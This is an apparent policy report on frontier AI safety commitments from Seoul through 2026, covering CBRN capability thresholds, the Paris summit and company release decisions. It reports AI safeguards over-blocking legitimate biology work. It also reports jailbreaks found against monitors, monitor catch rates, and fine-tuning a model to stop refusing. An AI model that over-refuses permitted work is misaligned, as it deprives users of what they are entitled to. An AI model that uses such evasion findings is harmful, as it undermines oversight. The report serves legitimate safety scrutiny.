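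The researchers produced a rough dollar estimate for cyberattacks but found the evidence on biology too thin to support a number. Most biology tests measure knowledge and planning, and experts have not agreed on how to measure AI's effect on some of the later, practical stages. The researchers judged a common lower threshold more achievable than a common upper one, but warned that the companies so far agree only on the wording of the lower one.

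### Zhipu and the Chinese commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, called AI safety a "crucial responsibility" in the UK government's announcement. The company, now known as Z.ai, had still not published a framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Zhipu answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute found it more transparent than other Chinese developers and credited it with some measures for responding to incidents. But the institute gave Zhipu a D- for safety frameworks and said even that rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation. Its report describes leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

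Other Chinese firms made their promises at home. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised safety assessments before release, red-teaming and more openness about what their models can and cannot do. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached several Chinese firms before the summit. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, which uses the same language in places.

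The Chinese commitments leave out thresholds, the central idea of the Seoul text. Singer suggests that limits on development looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to help the economy. Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese text includes a line on safety measures for open-source models. This addition is relevant to weapons risk if companies act on it, because users can strip the safeguards from such models.

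Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which says signatories should assess the "abuse of AI systems in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, though the phrase is even vaguer than "severe risks". They also report that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities without publishing the results.

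The clearest Chinese statements on biological and chemical weapons came from outside the companies. In September 2024 a government-backed standards committee and the national computer emergency team published non-binding guidance that lists their spread among the risks of AI. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released a model framework for developers to adopt, which gives Chinese companies a template in their own language for keeping the Seoul promise. Its "yellow lines" call for extra protection and its "red lines" can stop further development or release. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".

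### Letting companies set their own limits

Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, objects that companies write their own safety rules and then judge whether they have followed them. A company that finds its model over a threshold may have to delay a valuable product while its competitors carry on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, has acknowledged "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but outsiders can't easily check that. Vaguer thresholds also make it easier for a company to give in to the pressure without noticing.

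The usual reply is that nobody yet knows enough to set fixed rules. OpenAI's Anna Makanju praised the Seoul commitments for "refining approaches alongside the science", and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield welcomed their flexibility. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. AISI's results partly support this argument. If governments had set the limit in May 2024 at expert-level scores on a biology exam, the best models would already have exceeded it, and two years later it was still unclear how much those scores mattered for laboratory work.

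*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it, so the scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. They also reflect only what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do.

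A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. It would get only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, so immature science plausibly explains much of the weakness there. On governance it would get 75%, while the median score was 20%. Governance includes naming an executive responsible for risk and having internal auditors check decisions, both of which banks were doing long before large language models existed. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

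Some of the flexibility has little to do with science. In its framework, Meta promises to secure its most dangerous models against theft only as far as is "commercially practicable". Google warns in its own framework that its measures will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection. Google is right, and as Anterola and colleagues point out, this is an argument for common minimum thresholds, because without them a company with strict limits has a reason to relax those limits to match its rivals. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

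Gallagher would borrow a solution from accounting. In the United States, a private board of specialists, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the standards that auditors apply to companies. A similar board for AI could revise its tests as the science improved, which would address much of Ball's objection, and companies would no longer assess themselves against their own rules. The board would need a government willing to give it authority. Yoshua Bengio had said on the day of the Seoul announcement that the voluntary commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

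## May 2024 to February 2025: shared government thresholds and the Paris summit

In paragraph W3 of the Seoul ministerial statement, governments planned to set limits alongside the companies' own by identifying the point at which a frontier model's risks become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit in February 2025. A shared threshold could have given companies a common minimum standard on chemical and biological misuse, but governments didn't produce one, and the Paris statement did not mention the plan.

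### What the ministers promised in W3

Under W3, governments would work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which risk would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. The ministers had already given one example of such a capability, meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, but they still needed a way to decide how much help was meaningful.

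The AI Seoul Summit text committed countries to very little. They only "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". They did not assign the work to any organisation, so no one was responsible for missing the deadline. The UK government made the plan sound firmer in its press release, which described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The word "shared" does not appear in the summit text. Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary until her party lost power six weeks later, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

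### The OECD survey and other proposals

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, did the most visible work on shared thresholds. It opened a public consultation in July 2024 and cited Seoul as one of its reasons. In the announcement, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, it overstated the promise by saying that 27 countries had "committed to setting risk thresholds".

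The consultation drew 45 participants. A separate survey that autumn went to 379 experts, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported the average ratings.

The experts firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), which the Frontier AI Safety Commitments allow. They also opposed leaving this to governments alone (−0.42) and preferred panels that included both, along with academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). Their two highest-rated statements were that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54).

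Private-sector respondents differed from the rest on some points that matter for weapons risk. They tended to oppose separate thresholds for open-weight models (−0.42, compared with 0.52 for everyone else). They were also less supportive of requiring a company to notify an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33).

None of this was a proposal of the kind W3 described. The survey asked how thresholds should work in general, but not what level of chemical or biological help would be too much. It also did not ask directly whether thresholds were a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have made thresholds look more desirable than respondents thought they were.

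The OECD's expert group on the future of AI discussed preliminary survey results on 14 November 2024. According to the meeting summary (OECD, 2025), some participants questioned when thresholds were appropriate. They suggested that a threshold makes sense where risk rises sharply past a certain value, as with speed limits, but might not suit other cases. One project proposed for 2025 would have examined "red lines" that are technically achievable and politically feasible, but the group settled on scenarios of future AI capabilities and their effects instead. The full survey results were published in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit.

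The UK's main request for input was about company thresholds. *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* describes an invitation-only meeting for about 100 people that AISI held near San Francisco in November 2024 with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. The organisers asked "Who should set thresholds and why?" as part of a discussion of how companies could write better frameworks.

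The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, made the most direct attempt to fulfil W3. Its *AI risk thresholds* recommended that governments in Paris agree on interim thresholds described in words and later replace them with numbers where they could. A model might cross a threshold by making it easier to synthesise biological material, by copying itself or by improving its own code. Governments would combine these thresholds with a limit on training compute. CFG argued that regulators in radiology and food safety already rely on expert consensus where experimental data are scarce. It did not include a threshold for chemical weapons, although the Seoul ministers had named them.

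Even some of the summit process's strongest supporters seem to have forgotten the thresholds that governments were meant to set together. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published a month before the Paris summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues called for progress reports on three core initiatives: the company frameworks, the scientific report and the network of safety institutes. They did not include the government thresholds.

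### Compute, capability and risk

The OECD survey distinguished four types of threshold.

| Type | What it measures | Example | Support for having one (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Computing operations used to train the model | 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act | 0.28 |
| Capability | What the model can do, and which safeguards would be adequate | Extra protections once a model significantly helps a novice make a weapon | 1.13 |
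| Red line | A capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | Copying itself without human approval | 1.01 |
| Risk | The probability and severity of harm | One catastrophic aircraft failure per billion flight-hours | 1.07 |

Developers can estimate training compute before building a model, and outsiders can check it fairly easily. But compute is a poor guide to weapons risk because it does not show what the model learned. A small model trained on pathogen data could be more dangerous than a large one trained on legal documents. The experts therefore favoured using compute to decide which models need closer testing (0.68) and agreed that it should not be the only measure of whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

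Capability thresholds relate more directly to the risk of chemical and biological weapons, and companies already use them. But a model's capabilities alone do not show how likely an attack is or how many people it might kill.

A risk threshold takes both into account. It is the most principled type because it measures the harm that governments want to prevent, which also makes it the hardest to apply. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which limits each type of failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to one per billion flight-hours. If airlines flew 100 million hours a year, a type of failure exactly at the limit would occur about once a decade.

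It would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a billion per hour, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts instead. Suppose an aircraft is lost only if three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. The chance of losing it in any given hour is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion.

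That calculation is hard to reproduce for AI and weapons. A model's safeguards are not independent like those three systems, because someone who gets past one may use the same trick on the next. Attackers also choose when to try and can try again, whereas hydraulic pumps fail by accident. There is also no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. If a chat service handled a billion conversations a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would permit one every day. A yearly limit would avoid this problem, but someone would have to estimate the number of attackers and their chance of success, for which there is very little data.

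The experts surveyed agreed that risk estimates should inform decisions about releasing a model (1.22), but their average response to a strict rule against releasing any model over the risk limit was exactly zero. One workable compromise is to choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and test for those. The experts gave this modest support (0.56).

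The only limit that refers to the weapons treaties is one of the red lines. Western and Chinese scientists drew it up in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention". The second part is legally awkward because the conventions bind states, and software cannot breach them. Still, the proposal connected a limit on AI to the existing bans two months before the ministers cited the same conventions in Seoul.

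### The session in Paris and what followed

The UK institute and the OECD held a discussion of thresholds during the Paris summit with people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and several other organisations. According to the OECD, some participants thought numerical thresholds like aviation's would be difficult to set because frontier models keep changing and have many uses and little record of past accidents. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That is a good reason to start work on thresholds before the data are complete, but it doesn't show what the numbers should be.

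Participants noticed that companies often chose the same subjects for their thresholds: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. Some warned against groupthink. They also pointed out that a precise probability can hide a value judgement, since someone has to decide how much risk the public should bear. The meeting left open how to measure risk, how to build consensus and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, which are much the same questions that W3 was supposed to help answer.

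Governments had adopted no shared threshold for severe risks by August 2025, when Schuett and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate". None is known to have been adopted since. The EU's compute figure applies in 27 countries, but EU lawmakers had agreed on it before the ministers met in Seoul. It identifies models for closer regulation and does not measure how useful they are for weapons.

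The technical difficulty is only part of the explanation. W3 called for proposals, not finished thresholds, and the Centre for Future Generations proposed some. Governments could have published an interim definition of "meaningfully assist" and revised it as AISI and others learned more. But nobody in government was responsible for drafting one, and the next host had other priorities.

### The Paris statement

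France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave it five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The summit produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists wider access to AI, jobs and environmental sustainability among the main priorities.

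| Subject | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris statement, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | An example of a severe risk | Not mentioned |
| International law | CWC, BWC, Resolution 1540 and human rights law | Humanitarian law and human rights law |
| Shared government thresholds | Proposals planned before Paris | Not mentioned |
| International scientific report on AI safety | Governments awaited the final edition | Not mentioned |
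| AI safety institutes | A "unique role" in cooperation | Not mentioned |

The signatories of the Paris summit statement devoted one short paragraph to trust and safety. In it, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which in diplomatic texts means acknowledging the commitments without endorsing them. The only specific work they promised to continue in that paragraph was on information integrity and transparency.

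A footnote limited the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only". It is in the version that EU governments received on 7 February, Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which describes the limit as consistent with earlier summits. This would exclude a military weapons programme, but it does not explain the silence on terrorism. A commercial chat model is a civil product, and a private group that misuses one is not using military AI. (Paris also produced a separate text on military AI, which called for limits on fully autonomous systems. Only 26 countries supported it, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*.)

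The reference to humanitarian law is odd in a civil text, because that law mainly governs armed conflict. It prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but does little to address a lone attacker in peacetime. The broader term "international laws" would include the chemical and biological weapons conventions. However, the Paris signatories only called for "a global reflection" that takes respect for such laws into account, whereas the Seoul ministers had affirmed the importance of acting consistently with them.

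The statement changed little in the last days before the summit, and its paragraph on safety is the same in the 7 February draft and the final text. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU governments had already voted unanimously on the evening of 6 February to endorse the statement. The notice calls it an "NBI" (non-binding instrument).

### Who signed, and why two governments refused

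The Canadian list has 58 countries, including China, India and all 27 EU members, plus the EU itself and the African Union Commission. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had named chemical and biological weapons in Seoul, 21 signed in Paris. The six that did not sign were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The British government agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign because it felt that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", a spokesperson said in Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. The UK did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, and a government source rejected the suggestion that its refusal was an attempt to please Washington. The fact-checking charity Full Fact criticised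 the decision in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

Officials did not say which security questions they meant. Chemical and biological weapons are a plausible candidate, because three days after the summit the government renamed its safety institute and gave it a mandate that mentions them. But nobody has reported that Britain proposed a sentence about these weapons in Paris.

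The United States gave no official reason for not signing the Paris summit declaration, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the US disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Vice President JD Vance telling the summit that he was "not here to talk about AI safety" and warning that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

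According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, The Times reported that Washington had demanded a text without any reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement mentions the UN and the environment, so it met at most one of the three demands. None of the reported demands would have prevented a sentence about chemical or biological weapons.

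Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration because it wanted more on security, while the Trump administration seems to have objected mainly to parts of the agenda that had little to do with security.

### Failure on safety or a wider agenda

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the RUSI commentary, argued that discussions of risk at the summit were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Groups that wanted to present security research or company safety frameworks had to arrange their own events in hotels around Paris. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet similarly complained in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the official programme had no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks in Seoul. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

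Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, made the criticism closest to W3 in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. It noted that the Seoul summit had produced promises on risk thresholds and testing, and concluded that Paris "ignored them entirely". The criticism is fair to the statement but too harsh on the summit as a whole, given the AISI and OECD session and the companies that published frameworks just before the summit opened. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-chair of the OECD group that had launched the consultation on thresholds, called a leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

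The hosts had a serious argument for widening the agenda. AI affects jobs, energy use, competition and culture in every country, and most countries were not represented at Bletchley. The British summit was limited to about 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS, while Paris attracted more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. Singh and Verdier made the case on behalf of India and France in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. After leading a working group of 29 states and 23 other organisations for seven months, they concluded that AI needs "comprehensive" governance because it raises so many kinds of problem, including security, military use, language, competition and access.

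A wider agenda also made some practical agreements easier. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition announced a coalition of 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries (*New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path*, 2025). Founding members launched a platform for public interest AI, and President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France. Before the summit, Dennis and colleagues had acknowledged that a broader event could bring in emerging AI powers such as India, but worried it would dilute the work on safety.

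This argument justifies adding subjects, but it does not explain why the signatories dropped one. The Seoul ministers' statement had also covered innovation and inclusivity, and it still addressed weapons and treaties. Nor is the omission explained by the view of Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, that existential risks are "science fiction", because a chemical or biological attack need not threaten humanity's survival. Aum Shinrikyo had already attacked the Tokyo subway, and the scientific report published the month before the summit had covered AI help with pathogens and toxins.

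Most critics were concerned about human-level AI and losing control of it, and they seldom mentioned chemical or biological weapons. A narrower complaint, that 21 governments had dropped this risk after naming it nine months earlier, would have been harder to dismiss as science fiction.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to put safety back at the centre of such a large summit. He recommended a separate process for the security risks of the most advanced models, partly because the United States might accept something narrower. Campos and Touzet suggested dividing future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for the wider public interest. The Paris Declaration, a separate text on AI safety and security, followed in November 2026.

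## 2025 and 2026: what companies did when models reached their thresholds

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decided that a new model might give dangerous help with weapons, and released it with extra safeguards. None of them concluded that its model had crossed the threshold. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that a later model had crossed it. The company released that model too, but limited the unrestricted version to approved users.

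### The first three decisions

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It had released every earlier Claude model at ASL-2, which meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its files from opportunistic theft. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 at ASL-3. The tests in the Opus 4 *System card* included trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, expert red-teaming, virology questions and attempts to evade DNA order screening. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help described in its threshold.

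Anthropic said it had made the move "proactively", but its policy arguably left it little choice. The policy also required the higher standard for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so doubt alone was enough to trigger it.

The new protections centred on classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow class of CBRN material. They are designed to stop a long series of answers that would help someone make a weapon, not single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also monitored for jailbreaks, paid outsiders to find them, and applied more than 100 security controls against theft. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because a model's files are so large, a thief would need time to copy them out, which gives security staff a chance to notice. According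 to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing for the standard when its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not yet need it.

OpenAI made its decision in July, for ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for its user. It had given some warning. METR quotes its description of an earlier product, deep research, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. The results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) were mixed:

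- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs (42%).
- On practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down, it beat the 80th percentile of PhD experts (63%) but not the experts' consensus answers (80%).
- On ten questions that needed a thorough literature search, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5.
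- Seven biosecurity experts found it close to expert level on questions of knowledge, but thought some of its errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI treated the agent as High even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent met that threshold. It reasoned that several seemingly minor improvements could together bring a model to the threshold.

Google followed on 1 August. It sets an alert level below each threshold as an early warning, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached the alert level for CBRN. The model gave uplift "in some stages of some harm journeys", and Google wanted more study before deciding whether the model had reached the threshold itself.

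| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Not ruled out | Treated as High without definitive evidence | Alert level reached, threshold undecided |
| Blocking answers | Classifiers on requests and answers | Trained refusals and two layers of monitors on all traffic | Measures in the model and in the system around it |
| Dealing with users | Monitoring and a bounty for jailbreaks | Bans and, in extreme cases, reports to the police | Monitoring and limits on abusive accounts |
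| Preventing theft | New controls against sophisticated non-state attackers | Access controls, limits on outgoing data and insider-risk teams | Level 2 on RAND's security scale, already in place |

Under the Seoul commitments, companies should have been able to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, but in all three cases the company could not tell. The companies were right to act before they knew, but doing so also meant that none of them had to announce that it was selling a model over its own limit.

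### OpenAI's trial with novices

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped beginners. It first tried the method on experienced red-teamers with no background in biosafety, then recruited contractors trained in scientific or technical fields other than biology. After at least a day getting used to the product, each participant took two 60-minute quizzes, one on a toxin and one on a bacterium, with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about making the biological agent. They used ChatGPT agent for one quiz and search engines but no language model for the other. Graders gave partial credit based on how specific and complete each answer was. Judging by the group sizes, there were about 86 participants.

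| Average score (95% margin of error) | Search engines only | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin quiz | 44.7% (±4.3), 38 people | 50.5% (±7.9), 48 people |
| Bacterium quiz | 37.8% (±7.4), 48 people | 36.9% (±9.7), 33 people |

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). Judging from the margins of error, one standard deviation on the toxin quiz was about 23 points, so a large effect would have been a gain of roughly 14 points. The actual gain was 5.8 points. OpenAI's tests found no sign that the effect exceeded the 0.6 benchmark for either the toxin (P = 0.95) or the bacterium (P = 0.99).

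That is fairly good evidence against a large effect in this setting, but the toxin result is still compatible with a gain of 10 points. The test conditions also favored OpenAI. Participants had an hour, whereas OpenAI expects a real attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning. They used an early version of the product with safeguards on, so a low score could mean that the model knew little or that it refused to answer. The trial is therefore much more relevant to whether the product was safe to release than to whether the underlying model had crossed the High threshold.

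### From "not ruled out" to crossed

OpenAI next treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, and every model in the table below has at least that rating or Anthropic's equivalent. Anthropic now uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers meaningful help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with a basic technical background, and CB-2 concerns new weapons. OpenAI's High and Critical levels make a similar distinction.

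| Model | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Treated as reached | Not rated Critical |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Judged reached | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Rated High | Not rated Critical |

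Anthropic's wording became more definite between April and September 2026. *Section 2*, a summary of its April tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the CB-1 threshold as likely crossed. By September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had the capability. In July, OpenAI still wrote of "treating" its models as High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same rating for both GPT-6.2 models.

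Attention has since moved to new weapons. In June Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet placed it below CB-2. It also placed the less capable Opus 5 below CB-2. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among its policy changes. By September the test was whether a model could functionally replace rare expert talent. Revising a threshold as models approach it invites suspicion, even if the new version is better.

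Anthropic also responded differently to uncertainty about the two thresholds. In 2025, uncertainty about the lower one led it to add protections, but in September 2026, when it was uncertain about the upper one, it responded by releasing Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the model, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. In a review of that decision, MCNAIR pointed out that Anthropic had introduced its latest automated CB-2 test in May. The reviewers asked for new tests, larger trials with people and independent risk assessments.

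OpenAI has started to measure research ability more directly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one exploratory test in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics, and another in which it carries out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. These tests suit the Critical level better than an exam does, but a simulation omits much of the practical work that novices failed at in the 2025 laboratory trial.

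Google DeepMind, by contrast, revised its framework in September 2025, replacing "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with a definition that also covers moderately resourced attackers. It then judged that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, had not reached the revised level.

Real misuse may come from scientists rather than the novices these thresholds describe. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Such users already have much of the practical skill that novices lack.

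### How well the safeguards work

Once a model crosses the threshold, its safety depends on its safeguards. AISI found seven universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent's safeguards over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched them all. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's main monitor caught 84% of the prohibited material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless.

SecureBio has tested later models before release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 sufficiently minimised the risk, and no shared standard classed a 66% refusal rate as a failure.

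The November test went better. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading screening, though the versions with full safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every such request. The whole exchange took less than three weeks and was the kind of correction that the Seoul promises on outside testing were meant to produce.

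Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate science. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, a weaker model answered any query that the safeguards caught. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happened in under 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that some of those queries were harmless. Two months after the launch, the company cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but it still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

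Anthropic and OpenAI now give vetted researchers more freedom. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations must apply for Mythos. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also describes trust-based access, in this case to a specialised model. This makes better sense than one rule for everybody, but some of the risk now depends on how well applicants are vetted.

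### Chemical weapons receive less testing

All three companies set a single threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but they mostly test biology. OpenAI says it does this because biological threats could do more harm, and it uses the biological results to decide the rating for both. The contents list of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still labels the evaluations for High and Critical as biological. Google gave Deep Think multiple-choice chemistry questions but ran no open-ended chemistry assessment of its own, though its outside testers covered the subject. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 were also mainly biological, but its classifiers cover chemical weapons.

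OpenAI's first monitor for ChatGPT agent checked only whether a conversation concerned biology and, if it did, passed it to a second monitor for closer inspection. Based on that description, a purely chemical question would not have reached the second monitor. Other protections may have caught it, but OpenAI did not report a comparable test.

The severity argument is reasonable but incomplete. An engineered pathogen could spread, unlike a nerve agent, but expected harm also depends on how many attacks are attempted and how many succeed. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with a chemical weapon after its biological work had failed. A model's biology score may also be a poor guide to its chemistry ability, since AISI found models further ahead of experts in biology than in chemistry. The Seoul ministers named both chemical and biological weapons, so a company that tests thoroughly for only one has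 done about half of what they described.

### Has any company withheld a model?

In paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, companies promised to withhold any model they could not make safe enough. No company is publicly known to have withheld a general-purpose model because of chemical or biological risks. The best-known model kept from the public is Claude Mythos Preview, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic restricted it because it could find and exploit software flaws.

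Every company has concluded that its safeguards worked, so this does not prove that anyone broke the promise, but each company reached that conclusion itself. Google relied on an internal safety case, and OpenAI published a summary of an internal report. The companies have withheld only the version of a model without biological safeguards, which is limited to approved users.

A cybersecurity case suggests how companies might respond at the next level, Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, Astra. It described its preparations for the release and the remaining risks, then released the model. If a model were rated Critical for biology, its developer would probably follow a similar process, with stronger safeguards and restricted access, before seriously considering abandoning it.

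### Open-weight models

None of these protections works once a developer releases a model's weights, because the developer cannot ban a user or update a classifier on someone else's computer. An open-weight model therefore has to be safe without these protections, which makes paragraph IV much harder to satisfy.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since 2019, for more safety tests. This is perhaps the closest any developer has come to holding back a model on these grounds. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI's staff then trained the model to stop refusing requests and to get better at biology. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach its High threshold, and it released the original model in August.

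OpenAI also argued that existing open models came close to the altered model's scores on most of the biology tests. This is weaker reassurance than the comparison with a fixed threshold, because it relies on a moving baseline like Amazon's. Few other open-weight developers have published anything like the fixed-threshold comparison.

Six Seoul signatories never published a framework, and all of them except Inflection AI release open-weight models. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, never signed the Seoul commitments. Yet the best open-weight models of late 2026 are more capable in general than Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic added its stronger protections. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising remedy, but developers have to do it before training begins.

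### Anthropic's pause commitment and other revisions

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it lacked the safeguards the policy required for a model's capabilities. Version 3.0 dropped that unilateral commitment. It puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular risk reports. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps a narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic is leading the field and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

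Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that a single company probably could not meet the strictest security requirements, and that it was rarely scientifically clear whether a model had crossed a threshold, a claim the 2025 decisions support.

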